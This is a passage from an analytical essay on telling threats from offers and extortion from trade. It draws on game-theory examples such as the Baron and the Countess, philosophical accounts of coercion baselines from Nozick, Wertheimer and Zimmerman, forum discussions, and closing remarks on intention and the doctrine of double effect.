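The Baron compares the tactics by imagining that he has adopted each one and that the Countess knows it. Paying would take her from −100 to −110 if he always reveals the affair, and from 0 to −10 if he always keeps silent. Under the anti-blackmail tactic, paying would cause him to expose the affair. She does better by paying only under the blackmail tactic, where she gets −10 instead of −100. Her payment gives the Baron 10, his best possible result, so he chooses blackmail.

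The argument depends on the Countess treating the Baron's tactic as a fact she can't change. In the formula, his payoffs are 10 if she pays, 0 if he keeps silent and −100 if he blackmails her and she refuses. If she never pays, he would do better to keep silent, so blackmail is clearly a threat. He would need to be more than about 91 percent sure of payment for blackmail to be worth the risk.

Armstrong also sketched the two characters as computer programs. The Countess's program works out the Baron's tactic, accepts it as fixed and picks her better reply. The Baron's program first inspects her source code to check whether she can be moved, that is, whether she would accept his behaviour as fixed. It runs through his four tactics, and so considers threatening her, only if she would.

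According to Armstrong, Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two agents can't both have this vantage over each other, because each would have to treat the other's choice as fixed while also expecting the other to adapt. The Baron might try to claim it by insisting that he will tell unless the Countess pays, and she might try to claim it by insisting that she will never pay a blackmailer.

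One commenter under the post argued that whoever commits first wins. If commitments are public and the Baron has made his threat, we can infer that the Countess had not already committed to refusing. Another replied that committing "first" makes no sense, because an agent's source code already determines what it will do. Either way, her refusal can deter the Baron only if he knows about it when he chooses his tactic.

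Schelling gives practical examples of targets who make it known in advance that they cannot be moved. Traffic police used numbered tickets that they could not erase. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver had nothing left to concede, so the driver had no reason to threaten him. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock. But a target who becomes stubborn after the threatener has committed is too late, and both sides may suffer.

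The Countess's brother, the Archduke, could also help her by telling the Baron that he will shoot him if he blackmails her. If the Archduke would gain nothing by shooting a Baron who could not be deterred, his warning is a threat too. The response test therefore doesn't distinguish between extortion and the defence against it.

### Legal penalties

Participants in the *Planecrash* discussion tried to work out which punishments the story's characters would regard as threats. One of them contrasted exiling murderers with crucifying people who don't pay their taxes. Exile makes everyone else safer even if it never discourages another murder. Crucifixion uses up resources and benefits the government only if it frightens more people into paying.

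The utility test gives the same results. A government would exile a murderer who didn't mind leaving, because that person would still be dangerous, but it would have no reason to crucify tax evaders if nobody minded being crucified.

The crucifixion case also shows that the person harmed need not be the one whose behaviour the actor hopes to change. The government crucifies the tax evader to influence other taxpayers, since the evader will pay no more tax. "The target" in the response test therefore has to include everyone the act is meant to influence. Otherwise, making an example of someone would not count as a threat under the test.

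Most real penalties are mixed. Suppose a year in prison costs the state 40 and prevents crimes by the prisoner that would do 60 worth of damage in each of the first five years, but only 10 in each year after that. The state would want a five-year sentence even if prison deterred nobody. If it passes a ten-year sentence, the second five years make sense only as deterrence. The response test divides the sentence after year five, much as the utility test divided the loss of the burned painting.

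The same division applies to private punishment. Another participant recalled a part of the story in which someone steals a shirt, and tracking down the thief would cost more than the shirt was worth. The victim would go after the thief anyway because this discourages theft. By the response test, this policy is a threat, even though most people would call it justice.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to refuse all threats. Schelling's list of threats includes threats of war, threats to make a scene, and most of organised society's threats to prosecute crimes. An agent who ignored them all would park wherever it liked and accept the consequences. A participant in the discussion quoted the story's warning against building a civilisation that would stop working if people became more rational. A government that relies on terror is vulnerable in this way, because its revenue depends on people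 giving in to threats. But one taxpayer's refusal would accomplish little, just as one defendant can't end plea bargaining by going to trial.

### Changing the target's decision

In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Henry Ian Schiller argues that a person who utters a threat aims to get the listener to accept that they are now playing a different game, in which the listener's preferred choice will probably bring retaliation.

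His main example is the last slice of pizza at a department party. Biggs is standing beside it and would gain 5 by taking it. Wedge is across the room and would get 3 if Biggs left it for her. Without a threat, Biggs takes the slice. Suppose Wedge says she will punch him if he takes it. If he believes her, taking the slice is worth −10 to him, so he does better by leaving it and getting 0. Wedge has changed the payoffs Biggs thinks he faces, so she has threatened him.

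A warning can change a person's mind in the same way, but it describes a game they are already in. Schiller imagines shouting to someone that a rope bridge will break if they cross it. The bridge was weak before anyone spoke. If a third guest, Luke, tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Luke is also giving a warning, because he has no control over what Wedge does.

The distinction is less clear when speakers predict their own behaviour. In another version of the bridge case, someone says "If you cross I'll push you!" because they believe they will do it. Schiller leaves open whether this is a warning or a threat, though he points out that the speaker still has to decide whether to push. He informally asked people about signs reading "Trespassers will be shot" and got mixed answers.

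Under the response test, the bridge case depends on why the speaker would push. What the speaker says is a warning if pushing would be worthwhile even when the words had no effect, and a threat if the speaker adopted the plan only to keep the other person off the bridge.

Schiller's account handles bluffs better. If Wedge does not intend to punch anyone, we have to include what she led Biggs to expect in both tests. For Schiller, trying to make Biggs accept the new payoffs is enough for a threat. His account also covers threats that leave the demand or the harm unspoken, such as "Well, maybe I'll just go home" from someone who dislikes the group's choice of film.

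But what counts as a threat in conversation may not be what an agent should refuse. Schiller treats sadists as especially credible threateners because hurting people is their best response to a refusal. For the same reason, refusing them is unlikely to work.

### Where the two tests part

The table applies both tests to four difficult cases. The first verdict in each cell covers the actor's whole plan. Where starting later would change that verdict, the cell gives a second one.

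| Case | Response test | Utility test |
|---|---|---|
| A sadist demands money not to hurt the target | Not a threat | Purposeful |
| A robber would rather shoot than flee | Threat; not a threat if we start after the refusal | Purposeful; incidental if we start after the refusal |
| Carrying out the threat would cost nothing | Threat, because a tie satisfies the formula | Purposeful, if the actor would leave an indifferent target alone |
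| The target has lost the vase that the threatener demands | Threat; not a threat if we start after the vase breaks | Purposeful; incidental if we start after the vase breaks |

Suppose hurting the target brings the sadist 10 units of trouble and risk but 30 units of pleasure from the suffering. He is 20 ahead even if the target never pays, so by the response test he isn't making a threat. But the harm is purposeful, as it was for the person who blows up cars to enjoy the owners' distress. Because he would spare the target for money, his demand is also a threat by the utility test.

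The tests give different results because the sadist, like the spiteful builder, benefits directly from the target's dislike. In Straffin's terms, the sadist is making a promise, because he gives up a pleasure worth 20 if the target pays. *Credible commitments* similarly distinguishes threats, which leave their maker worse off when they fail, from promises, which do so when they succeed.

The response test is more useful here for an agent deciding whom to refuse, because refusing would not stop this sadist. If his pleasure were worth only 5, the violence would leave him 5 worse off without a payment, and he would be making a threat by both tests. But the target may not be able to tell how much he enjoys it.

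Angelo, in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, makes a purer threat. He intends to kill a prisoner and has no interest in torturing him. When the prisoner's sister pleads for his life, Angelo proposes a dishonourable bargain, and after she declines, he threatens to torture her brother. Schelling observes that the torture is valuable to Angelo only as something to threaten. If he could not have reached the sister, he would have had no use for the torture.

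Someone like Angelo can make his threats more convincing by hiring a sadist to carry them out. Schelling mentions this tactic of giving sadists the authority to punish. The sadist would punish for his own reasons, so testing his behaviour alone would reveal no threat. But the employer gave him the authority only because it would make victims comply, so the response test has to cover the employer's decision too.

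A commenter on a later story by Armstrong gave a subtler example from the television series *24*. A president's former wife has evidence that would ruin him but would also incriminate her, so she can't credibly threaten to release it. She sells it to his election rival, who would benefit from publishing it and can therefore demand that the president withdraw. The rival's demand isn't a threat by the response test, since the rival would benefit from publishing even if the president refused to withdraw. But publication would send the former wife to prison. She sells the evidence only because she expects the president to give in, so her sale makes the plan a threat.

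In the robber's case, the answer depends on when the question is asked. Suppose that staying at home is worth 0 to the robber and a successful robbery is worth 40. If the victim refuses, fleeing is worth −60, because it leaves a witness, and shooting is worth −30. After the refusal, the robber prefers to shoot. But a robber who knew that the victim would refuse would have stayed at home, since 0 is better than −30.

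*Extortion and trade negotiations* includes both comparisons among its conditions for extortion, so carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than backing down and worse than never having made the threat. The robber meets only the second condition. If we required both, his demand wouldn't count as a threat, and a robber could avoid the definition by making it dangerous for himself to back down. The response test requires only that carrying out the threat be worse for the robber than staying at home.

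In the *Planecrash* discussion of a robber like this, one participant objected that if shooting is safer for the robber than leaving a witness, the victim has little reason to cooperate, because the robber might shoot him anyway. The robber would need to promise not to. Alternatively, the police might put much more effort into solving a murder than into finding someone who left the victim tied up, and a victim who knows this can believe that cooperation will save him. He is then better off for having heard the demand, because the robber would have shot someone who couldn't understand it. That helps him decide what to do once the gun is out, but it doesn't make the original plan any less of a threat.

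The formula allows a tie so that it covers threats that wouldn't harm the person who carries them out. In *The Blackmail Equation*, a stranger knows about the Countess's affair. If exposing it wouldn't harm the stranger, his payoffs are 10, 0 and 0. He has no reason to reveal the affair except to get paid, so it seems right to call his demand a threat. Straffin's definition excludes it because the stranger isn't harmed. The utility test needs a rule for breaking ties here, as it did when both of the builder's routes cost the same.

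Refusing gives little protection against such a person. The stranger gains 10 with probability *p* and otherwise loses nothing, so even a tiny chance of payment makes the demand worthwhile. The response test correctly identifies his motive, but the argument for refusing threats depends on threateners having something to lose.

In the later story, the Baron gives an Acolyte his letters from the Countess, with instructions to publish them unless she hands over a priceless vase. A servant breaks the vase while chasing the Countess's griffon, so she can no longer comply. The Acolyte publishes the letters anyway, as instructed, which embarrasses both lovers.

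The Baron gave the order because he thought the Countess minded publication and would surrender the vase. Both tests identify the threat if we apply them to the order and use what he believed when he gave it. By the time the letters come out, however, the Countess can't prevent it and the Baron has nothing to gain. The Acolyte would have published them even if the Countess no longer minded, so the harm at this stage counts as incidental. If R were the Countess's actual response instead of the one the Baron expected, the first inequality would fail, and an extortionist could escape the definition by misjudging how the target would respond.

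A commenter suggested that the Baron got into trouble because he had considered only two outcomes, that the Countess would do what he wanted or that she wouldn't. He had no instructions for a Countess who was willing but unable. If he had known about her inability before giving the order, it would have protected her as well as a firm refusal.

A worse problem for the response test is that it counts refusing to give in to threats as a threat. Suppose the Countess adopts a policy of never paying. If this makes the Baron keep silent, she gets 0. If he would go ahead regardless, she would get −10 by paying and −100 by refusing. Her payoffs in the formula are therefore 0, −10 and −100, which satisfy both inequalities. If the Baron does go ahead, her refusal also lowers his payoff by 110, from 10 to −100.

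A participant in the *Planecrash* discussion asked whether "I will ignore all threats" is a threat, and another agent agreed that it would be on the game-theoretic definition. Whether her policy harms the Baron depends on which outcome we measure his loss from, and the formula doesn't determine which to use. Her refusal harms him if we measure from the outcome in which she pays. If we measure from the outcome in which he makes no threat, her policy doesn't harm him, because he could have left her alone and got 0, and he does worse only if he carries out his own plan.

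## Worse off than what? The choice of baseline

Whether the Countess's refusal harms the Baron depends on the baseline, which is the outcome we measure from. The same is true of any claim that one agent has harmed or benefited another.

The wording of a demand doesn't tell us which baseline to use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains, an offer to do something good only if you pay has the same logical structure as a threat to do something bad unless you pay. A robber could say "Your money or your life", and so could a company with the only cure for your illness. Either way, you can pay and live or keep your money and die. But you would have kept both if the robber hadn't shown up, whereas you would have died if the company didn't exist.

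The encyclopedia distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the outcome the target likes less with the baseline. The robber will hurt a passer-by who keeps her valuables, which is worse than an ordinary walk home, so he is making a threat. A salesman won't give a customer a holiday without payment, but most people get no free holidays anyway, so he is making an offer.

This works only once we have a baseline. Suppose a stranger wants 10 not to blow up your car, which is worth 100 to you. If the baseline is an intact car, refusing leaves you 100 worse off. If it is a wrecked car, refusing leaves you no worse off and paying leaves you 90 better off, so the stranger is selling you a car at a tenth of its value. By that second baseline, he would be giving you 100 if he asked for nothing and left the car alone.

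### An outcome that can no longer happen

In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Nesov begins with the intuitive answer that people judge plans against a default, which is to do nothing. A blackmailer gives you two options that are both worse for you than the default, one of which suits the blackmailer better. In trade, the offer is better for you than the default.

The car owner's default payoff is 0, but after a demand from someone who is certain to carry out the threat, the owner can get only −10 or −100. Nesov asked why the default should affect the choice when neither option yields it.

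Someone in the thread answered that the blackmailer could have chosen not to blackmail you. Nesov replied that by the time you face the demand, this is as counterfactual as the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity, giving you $1,000. If any unreachable outcome can be a baseline, we could use the monster's gift, and then nearly every deal would leave you worse off. The other participant pointed out that a convincing commitment to refuse would have prevented the demand, whereas no commitment of yours would have produced the monster's gift.

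That reply contains most of the eventual answer, but Nesov still wanted to know what justified it. He thought the correct action could depend on how an agent reasons about situations it knows are impossible, and that nobody had explained what makes such reasoning correct.

Another participant observed that the default can sometimes still be reached, because a blackmailer can back down. If the car's owner can show a police record of having lost a set of tyres rather than hand over $20, the man with the bomb may move on to someone more likely to pay. Nesov asked people to assume that backing down was impossible. That case is harder, and it matters more if threateners can commit to their threats.

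### Doing nothing

One reason to favour inaction as the baseline is that acting uses the actor's resources. A commenter in the thread argued that, for this reason, not blowing up your car and not giving you food are both defaults. This gives the right answer for the car bomber and the grocer. Nesov similarly suggested that the default might be the outcome in which agents spend fewer resources as a means to something else, though he said he didn't see it clearly.

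Suppose, though, that the stranger planted the bomb last night and it will go off at noon. If he does nothing now, you lose the car, and disarming the bomb would take him some effort. With a baseline that starts now, his demand for payment counts as an offer. We can correct this by starting the baseline before he planted the bomb, just as we had to start it before the builder signed his contract and before the thief stole the painting.

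Using an earlier baseline doesn't help with another case from the thread. A child is drowning in a pond, and a bystander who had nothing to do with the child falling in says he will pull the child out only if you give him $1,000. If he does nothing, the child drowns, so compared with that outcome his offer is very generous. The participant who described the case said it felt like blackmail. He suggested that we complain of blackmail when someone threatens to push us below a Schelling point, an outcome that people expect one another to settle on without discussion. Between strangers, that outcome is usually to leave each other alone, but it can change when a child is drowning.

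Another commenter thought the default in this case was saving the child, because that is what someone should do. In her similar example from marriage, a wife who demands money for being faithful is extorting it, because she is supposed to be faithful anyway. But if she really wants a divorce, she may let her husband pay her to stay. On this view, whether a demand is extortion depends on what people owe each other.

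### What usually happens and what ought to happen

Philosophers have been arguing about the choice of baseline since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). Nozick measured a proposal against the normal, natural or expected course of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all these words are ambiguous. For example, what we expect of people can mean what they usually do or what they should do.

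Nozick's best-known example shows that the two meanings can give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every day, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he says he will skip the beating if the slave performs a disagreeable task. Suppose a beating is worth −50 to the slave and the task −20. If the baseline is what usually happens, refusing leaves the slave at the usual −50 and accepting improves the day by 30, so the owner is making an offer. If the baseline is what ought to happen, nobody would beat the slave at all, so refusing leaves the slave at −50 instead of 0, and the owner is making a threat.

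The predictive baseline has a clear advantage with strangers, because we can often predict what people will do without agreeing on what they should do. But it also favours a threatener with a long history of harm. If a gang has smashed a shop's windows every Friday for a year, its demand for money to stop counts as an offer, because the shopkeeper already expects broken windows. The baseline can also classify ordinary business as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a handout from a university ethics course, describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

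The moral baseline fails in another of Nozick's cases, which Zimmerman (1981) discusses alongside the slave case in *Coercive Wage Offers*. A dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. If the dealer ought not to be selling drugs at all, an addict who refuses and gets no drugs ends up with the morally required result, so this baseline makes the demand an offer. Nozick thought it was a threat, and he let the recipient's preferences decide whenever the moral and usual baselines conflict. The slave prefers the morally required course of events and the addict prefers the usual one, so both have received threats.

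Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines disagree. But people can prefer almost anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a worker would like to be paid for doing nothing, and a household would like free electricity. If these preferences set the baseline, an employer who proposes to fire people for shirking and a power company that proposes to cut off customers for not paying are both making coercive threats. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr accepted a similar result, that Smith is coercing Jones if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith watching television and Smith offers to stop for a fee.

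Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline instead. On his account, a proposal is a threat if the proposer will make a recipient who refuses worse off than they ought to be, which Wertheimer often took to mean violating their rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice except to give in. Wertheimer recognised that other baselines were useful too, and thought the choice among them depended on what was at issue.

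The case for a moral baseline is strongest when two people say the same thing but have different duties. White, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, imagines someone who says he won't investigate the theft of your jewels unless you pay him $1,000. A private investigator may say this, but a police detective may not, because the detective already has a duty to investigate. The size of the harm doesn't explain such differences. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee whose reports are late, but may not threaten to slash the employee's tyres, even though the employee would much rather lose his tyres than his job.

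White also gives counterexamples in which a threat is wrong even though nobody has a duty to avoid the threatened act. It may be permissible to reveal someone's secret but wrong to demand money for keeping it. You may destroy the only copy of your own book manuscript, but you shouldn't threaten to do so to make someone go out with you. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, doubts that the wrongness of the act explains the wrongness of the threat even when both are wrong. Picking someone's pocket is wrong, but warning them first mostly helps them protect their wallet. Anderson thinks a credible threat is wrong because the threatener uses power over the target to limit what the target can do.

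For our purposes, the main difficulty is that we can't infer what people will do from their duties. The slave may be entitled to an ordinary day without a beating, but this owner will beat him if he refuses. Refusing gets the slave −50 instead of −20, and it doesn't deter an owner who was beating him anyway. The second half of Wertheimer's test also serves a different purpose from ours. Zimmerman imagines someone who says he will throw ink on your $200 blazer unless you give him $199. It is unclear whether you would be coerced, since giving in saves you only a dollar. But if he would gain nothing by ruining the blazer, you have as much reason to be known for refusing him as for refusing a robber.

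### Who made the starting point so bad?

Zimmerman objected to the moral baseline partly because it turns disputes about coercion into disputes about justice. Socialists and their opponents had argued for generations about whether capitalists coerce workers into taking bad jobs, and both sides thought they were arguing about freedom. If coercion depended on prior rights, they would first have to settle whether capitalism is just, and after that it would no longer matter whether to call it coercive.

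He proposed using the normal course of events as the baseline in every case, and accepting that the slave owner makes a genuine offer. An offer can still be coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point and the person making the offer is preventing the recipient from having it. The slave would much rather be free, and his owner keeps him enslaved.

Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man and leaves him on the beach of an island where the only jobs are terrible. He plans to return the next day and offer the man work, but the owner of the island's other factory arrives first and makes a similar offer. Both offers are better than starving, and both exploit the man's position. Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper's offer is coercive, because only the kidnapper took the man away from the better jobs on the mainland.

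By the same reasoning, a passer-by who charges a drowning man his life savings exploits him without coercing him. If the passer-by had removed the life jacket from the boat beforehand, knowing that the man couldn't swim, the offer would be coercive. The distinction helps an agent choose whom to refuse. Someone who removes life jackets to sell rescues will stop if nobody pays, but an indifferent passer-by who is refused will leave the man to drown.

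But Zimmerman was unsure about a pair of cases that an editor suggested. In one, someone steals the car you need for work and offers to return it if you do a disagreeable job. In the other, you stole the car from him years ago, and he takes it back before making the same offer. Both times he removes you from a situation you much prefer. If the offers seem different, it is because of who owned the car, and Zimmerman hoped to do without that moral information.

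### What if the actor expected no response?

Under *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a commenter suggested using as the default what the other player would do if they did not see you as able to respond to incentives. By this test, the bystander at the pond would be blackmailing you if he would otherwise have saved the child without payment. An agent that cares only about making paperclips would have walked past, so its request for $1,000 is a trade.

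This baseline explains why the same words can be a threat from one person and an offer from another. Suppose the bystander loses 10 by jumping in. If he cares enough about the child to value the rescue at 50, he would jump in unpaid and come out 40 ahead, so he stays on the bank only to get your money, and his demand is a threat. If he values the rescue at 5, he won't jump in unpaid, so his demand is an offer that creates a chance of rescue where there was none.

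You may not know which bystander you have met. Even if we value the child's life at only $1,000,000, refusing is worth the risk only if you are more than 99.9 percent sure that he would help anyway. So even when the classification is correct, you can still have very good reason to pay.

The baseline is essentially the one used in the response test, where we imagine a target that nothing can influence. One commenter objected that an agent incapable of responding to incentives isn't well defined, and Nesov asked which action would count as "not responding". Perhaps the parent hands over $1,000 by default, which would also keep the child alive. If the imaginary parent always pays, a bystander who believes this has good reason to ask for the money. To get the intended answer, we have to stipulate that the unresponsive target refuses, which is itself a choice of baseline.

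The commenter who proposed the idea noticed another weakness. If the default depends on what you would have done anyway, you benefit from becoming more sadistic, because your threats will then look like offers. The commenter replied that you wouldn't have changed yourself in this way unless you already saw the target as responsive. The case is like the builder's contract, except that you change your personality instead of adding a penalty clause, and the remedy is again to set the baseline before the change.

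The firefighters' strike, also from Nesov's thread, is harder because each side can accuse the other. City hall says the union endangers people by walking out, and the union says city hall endangers them by refusing a fair wage. Suppose the firefighters have always worked for 100 and now want 110. If the baseline is inaction, they are free to stay at home, so they are offering their labour at a new price. If the baseline is the normal course of events, the strike is a threat. But if the city had instead raised wages by 10 every year, the normal course would include the raise, and the city would have been the first to depart from it. A moral baseline requires the two sides to agree on the fair wage, which is what they are arguing about.

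If the baseline is an unresponsive city, whether the strike is a threat depends on the firefighters' alternatives. If they would keep working for 100 if they knew the city would never pay more, the strike is a threat. If they would leave for better jobs, it is only a warning. The same question applies to the city, which may be able to afford 110 and be holding out only because it expects the union to give in. One participant compared the dispute to a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to swerve. When neither does, both are worse off than if both had given way, and each can truthfully say that the other caused the loss.

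| Case | Inaction | Normal course | What is owed | No response expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a bomb he has not yet planted | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat, if he gains nothing from the explosion |
| Slave owner who beats the slave daily | Threat | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| Bystander who would have saved the child | Offer | Threat, if people usually help | Threat | Threat |
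| Bystander who would have walked on | Offer | Threat, if people usually help | Threat | Offer |
| Striking firefighters | Offer | Threat, if wages are normally 100 | Disputed | Threat, if they would work for 100 |

### Being known as someone who pays

In a LessWrong discussion of how someone might extort a learning algorithm, a commenter proposed a distinction between extortion and trade that doesn't mention a default. Under this expectation test, you are worse off if other people expect you to pay extorters, and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. The commenter suggested that this could serve as the definition, but allowed that there might be better ones and that the boundary is a bit blurry.

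Let W(pay) be how well the target does overall when others expect it to pay and it pays. Let W(refuse) be how well it does overall when others expect it to refuse and it refuses. A demand is extortion if W(pay) is lower than W(refuse), and trade if W(pay) is higher. The mayor with dark secrets gets −10 as a known payer and 0 as a known refuser, so the mayor is facing extortion. The buyer who badly needs the goods gets 90 as a known payer and 0 as a known refuser, so the seller is offering a trade.

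This baseline also distinguishes the two builders. An owner who pays 30 to the builder with the cheaper detour is 30 worse off than with a reputation for refusing, which would have prevented any loss. An owner who pays 30 for a detour from the builder who would have crossed the land anyway is 20 better off, because refusing would have led to a loss of 50.

A comment under *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* already gave the reasoning behind this. If you cooperate with a blackmailer, people will spend resources digging up dirt on you or kidnapping your relatives, whereas if you cooperate with a trader, they will spend them acquiring things you might want to buy. The commenter thought the distinction came from what you want the other party to do, not from a baseline in the initial offer.

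He compared blackmail to an addiction. Your first choice is not to be addicted. If you are addicted, at any moment you would rather take the drug than go without, but taking it today means you will be addicted tomorrow. A strong compulsion to refuse the drug therefore gets you your first choice. If addiction were pleasant and being free of it were the worst outcome, the compulsion would be useless. Like the compulsion, a disposition to refuse blackmail is valuable because it changes which situations you end up in.

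A sceptic replied that the distinction wasn't clear, because people pay only when they expect to be better off than if they didn't. The sceptic listed three demands and asked which kind each was: pay $5 or get no hamburger, pay $60 or find a lock on your storage unit, and tip every day or have your latte made with a little less care.

The hamburger is the easy case, since a café has a reason to open near people who buy hamburgers. For the storage unit, the answer depends on who owns the lock. If the storage company locks out tenants who are behind on the rent, people known to pay will find units to rent, unlike people known not to pay. If a stranger goes around fitting locks, tenants are better off being known for refusing to pay. For the latte, the answer depends on what the barista does for customers who will never tip. If they get an ordinary latte and tippers get a better one, the tip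 buys the better latte. But if the barista would make every latte carefully in a café where nobody tipped, and spoils some only to encourage tipping, regular customers are worse off for being known as people who might give in and tip.

The sceptic also suggested that rain threatens to make you wet unless you carry an umbrella. The commenter replied that people make threats because they expect you to change your behaviour, whereas the weather doesn't depend on how you would respond. Under the expectation test, the rain is neither extortion nor trade, since your reputation can't affect the weather.

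### Where the baseline went

In a similar exchange elsewhere on the forum, someone objected that "counterfactual" was just another word for "default". The reply was that we can call a counterfactual the default as long as we choose the right one. It should be what would have happened if the target had behaved differently, or if others had expected the target to, rather than what would have happened if the extorter had decided not to extort.

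This largely answers Nesov. Neither the mayor nor the car owner can go back to before the demand, but an agent can choose a policy that affects how often it receives such demands. The outcome with no demand matters because the agent's policy helps determine whether it happens. A gift from the Flying Spaghetti Monster doesn't matter in this way, because no policy the agent could adopt would produce one.

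The expectation test therefore still uses a baseline, W(refuse), but we have a reason for choosing it. Bargaining theorists face a related problem in choosing the disagreement point, the payoffs the parties receive if they fail to agree. To use the expectation test, we need to predict how other people would treat a known refuser, but we don't need a history of past behaviour or an agreement about rights. There are several ways to make this prediction.

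One difficulty is deciding which demands the reputation covers. The two thieves from earlier send the same ransom note, but one would have stolen the painting anyway and the other steals only for the ransom. An owner known to pay loses 60 to either thief, while an owner known to refuse loses 100 to the first and nothing to the second. If the owner can't tell the notes apart and a fraction *s* of would-be thieves are of the first kind, an owner known to refuse loses an average of 100*s* per would-be thief, compared with 60 for an owner known to pay, so paying is the better policy when *s* is above 0.6. The same note then counts as extortion in a city where *s* is below 0.6 and as trade in a city where it is above. That may be the right advice for the owner, but it is odd for whether a thief is committing extortion to depend on how common each kind of thief is.

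The result also depends on which reputations we compare. Philosophers call a proposal that combines a threat with an offer a "throffer". Suppose a handyman says he will mend your fence, which is worth 30 to you, for 10, and will do 50 worth of damage to your windows if you refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies throffers as threats, because the worse of the two results is below the baseline. Under the expectation test, this proposal counts as a trade. Known payers gain 20 from having the fence mended, and known refusers get 0 if the handyman leaves them alone. But a third reputation would be more useful, for hiring handymen who ask politely and refusing those who threaten damage. If the handyman would drop the threat for such a customer, the customer would still gain 20 without encouraging anyone to make threats.

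The purse snatcher example shows that the expectation test can classify legitimate defence as extortion. A forum user had defined extortion as an offer whose maker knows that the recipient would do best if the maker had treated rejection as certain. Another user applied this to a woman who will kick, scratch and call for help if anyone grabs her purse. In effect, she offers not to make trouble for anyone who leaves the purse alone. Suppose a thief gains 40 from a victim who doesn't fight back, loses 10 to one who does, and gets 0 by leaving her alone. If she expects fighting to deter him, she is ready to fight, so he stays away and gets 0. If she knows he will carry on regardless, she doesn't bother to fight, and he gets 40. He does best when she treats his rejection of her offer as certain, so by this test she is extorting good behaviour from him.

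The second user thought the difference was that she is keeping something that is hers, unlike a child who throws tantrums in shops to get toys. That distinction depends on ownership, so it brings back the moral baseline. We could also accept the result, since the test was only meant to advise the target. A thief who cares only about his own payoff would want a reputation for ignoring kicks. But if he and his victims all refuse to give in to what each regards as extortion, they will often end up fighting.

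In one respect the expectation test does better than the other two. A LessWrong writer imagined a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells the photographs back to them. The writer then supposed that nobody had set out to catch anyone. Some photographers happen to work near places where couples meet, and only they earn enough to stay in business. Each might have chosen the same street even if couples didn't mind being photographed or never paid, so the utility test and the response test may not flag their choices. But if couples were known for refusing to pay, these photographers would go out of business like the rest, leaving fewer cameras on the street. The expectation test can detect this because it depends on what happens to the target, whether or not anyone planned it.

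### The target who does not mind

The utility test also requires a choice of baseline, although it seemed to avoid one. We ask what the actor would do if the target were indifferent, then measure the real target's loss relative to that behaviour, a(u_0). We choose this baseline when we decide what the target is indifferent to.

The drowning child case shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose a bystander who would have jumped in for free waits on the bank for the parent to pay him $1,000. If we make only the parent indifferent, the child still wants to live and the bystander still cares about that, so he jumps in. Measured from this outcome, letting the child drown is purposeful harm to the parent. We could instead treat whether the child drowns as the matter at stake, and make everyone the bystander cares about indifferent to it, including the child. If he would have jumped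 in only because the child minded drowning, he now stays on the bank whatever the parent does. The parent's loss is then incidental, even though the real bystander makes the same demand for the same reason in both versions.

Whether the harm to the slave is purposeful or incidental depends on why the owner beats him. If the owner enjoys the slave's suffering, the harm is purposeful, because he would not beat a slave who was indifferent to it. If he beats people out of habit, the harm is incidental, because he would beat even an indifferent slave. The slave has the same moral claim in both cases, and if the beatings were never connected with his behaviour, refusing also has the same result.

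The strike can be compared with what would happen in at least two indifferent cities. A city that didn't mind fires would offer the firefighters nothing, and they would stay at home. The real city, which does mind fires, would be as badly off with that outcome as it is during the strike, so the harm is incidental. Another city might mind fires as much as the real one but have enough volunteers to put them out, and so not care whether the professionals turn up. If it would still pay them 100, and they have nowhere better to work, they would gain nothing by walking out and would report for duty. The real city is worse off during the strike than it would be with that outcome, so by this baseline the harm is purposeful.

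## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The utility test alters what the target wants, but the alteration can be hard to specify, as with the two indifferent cities. We could instead leave the target's wants unchanged and ask what the actor was trying to achieve. But an objection in the LessWrong thread is that source code "just does stuff", which makes it unclear what a program could do on purpose.

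According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), computer scientists still have no agreed formal definition of intention, and a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls the search for one the road to hell. *Towards Responsible AI* also repeats the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between three forms of intention: intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and doing one thing with the intention of achieving another, such as typing in order to finish a thesis. Every builder in the road cases builds intentionally, so identifying a threat depends on what the builder hopes to achieve by choosing that route.

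According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), the legal philosopher Antony Duff defined this last kind of intention as wanting a result, believing that an act might bring it about, and acting because of that belief. His definition does not mention plans or inner speech. A program that learns from rewards could arguably meet it, though the paper admits that calling anything in such a program a belief may be a stretch.

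### The doctrine of double effect

Moral philosophers distinguish harm that someone intends from harm that they only foresee. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) uses an example from earlier work in which you go to the dentist to have a tooth filled, knowing that it will hurt. You intend the filling but not the pain.

The doctrine of double effect uses this distinction to decide when a harmful act is permissible. As Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner put it in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, the agent must intend the good effects and must not intend the bad ones, either as an end or as a means. The good must also outweigh the bad.

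The main illustration is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one man. His death is a side effect, because you would still pull the lever if the side track were empty. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Hitting him is now a means of saving them, and people tend to find pulling the lever less acceptable.

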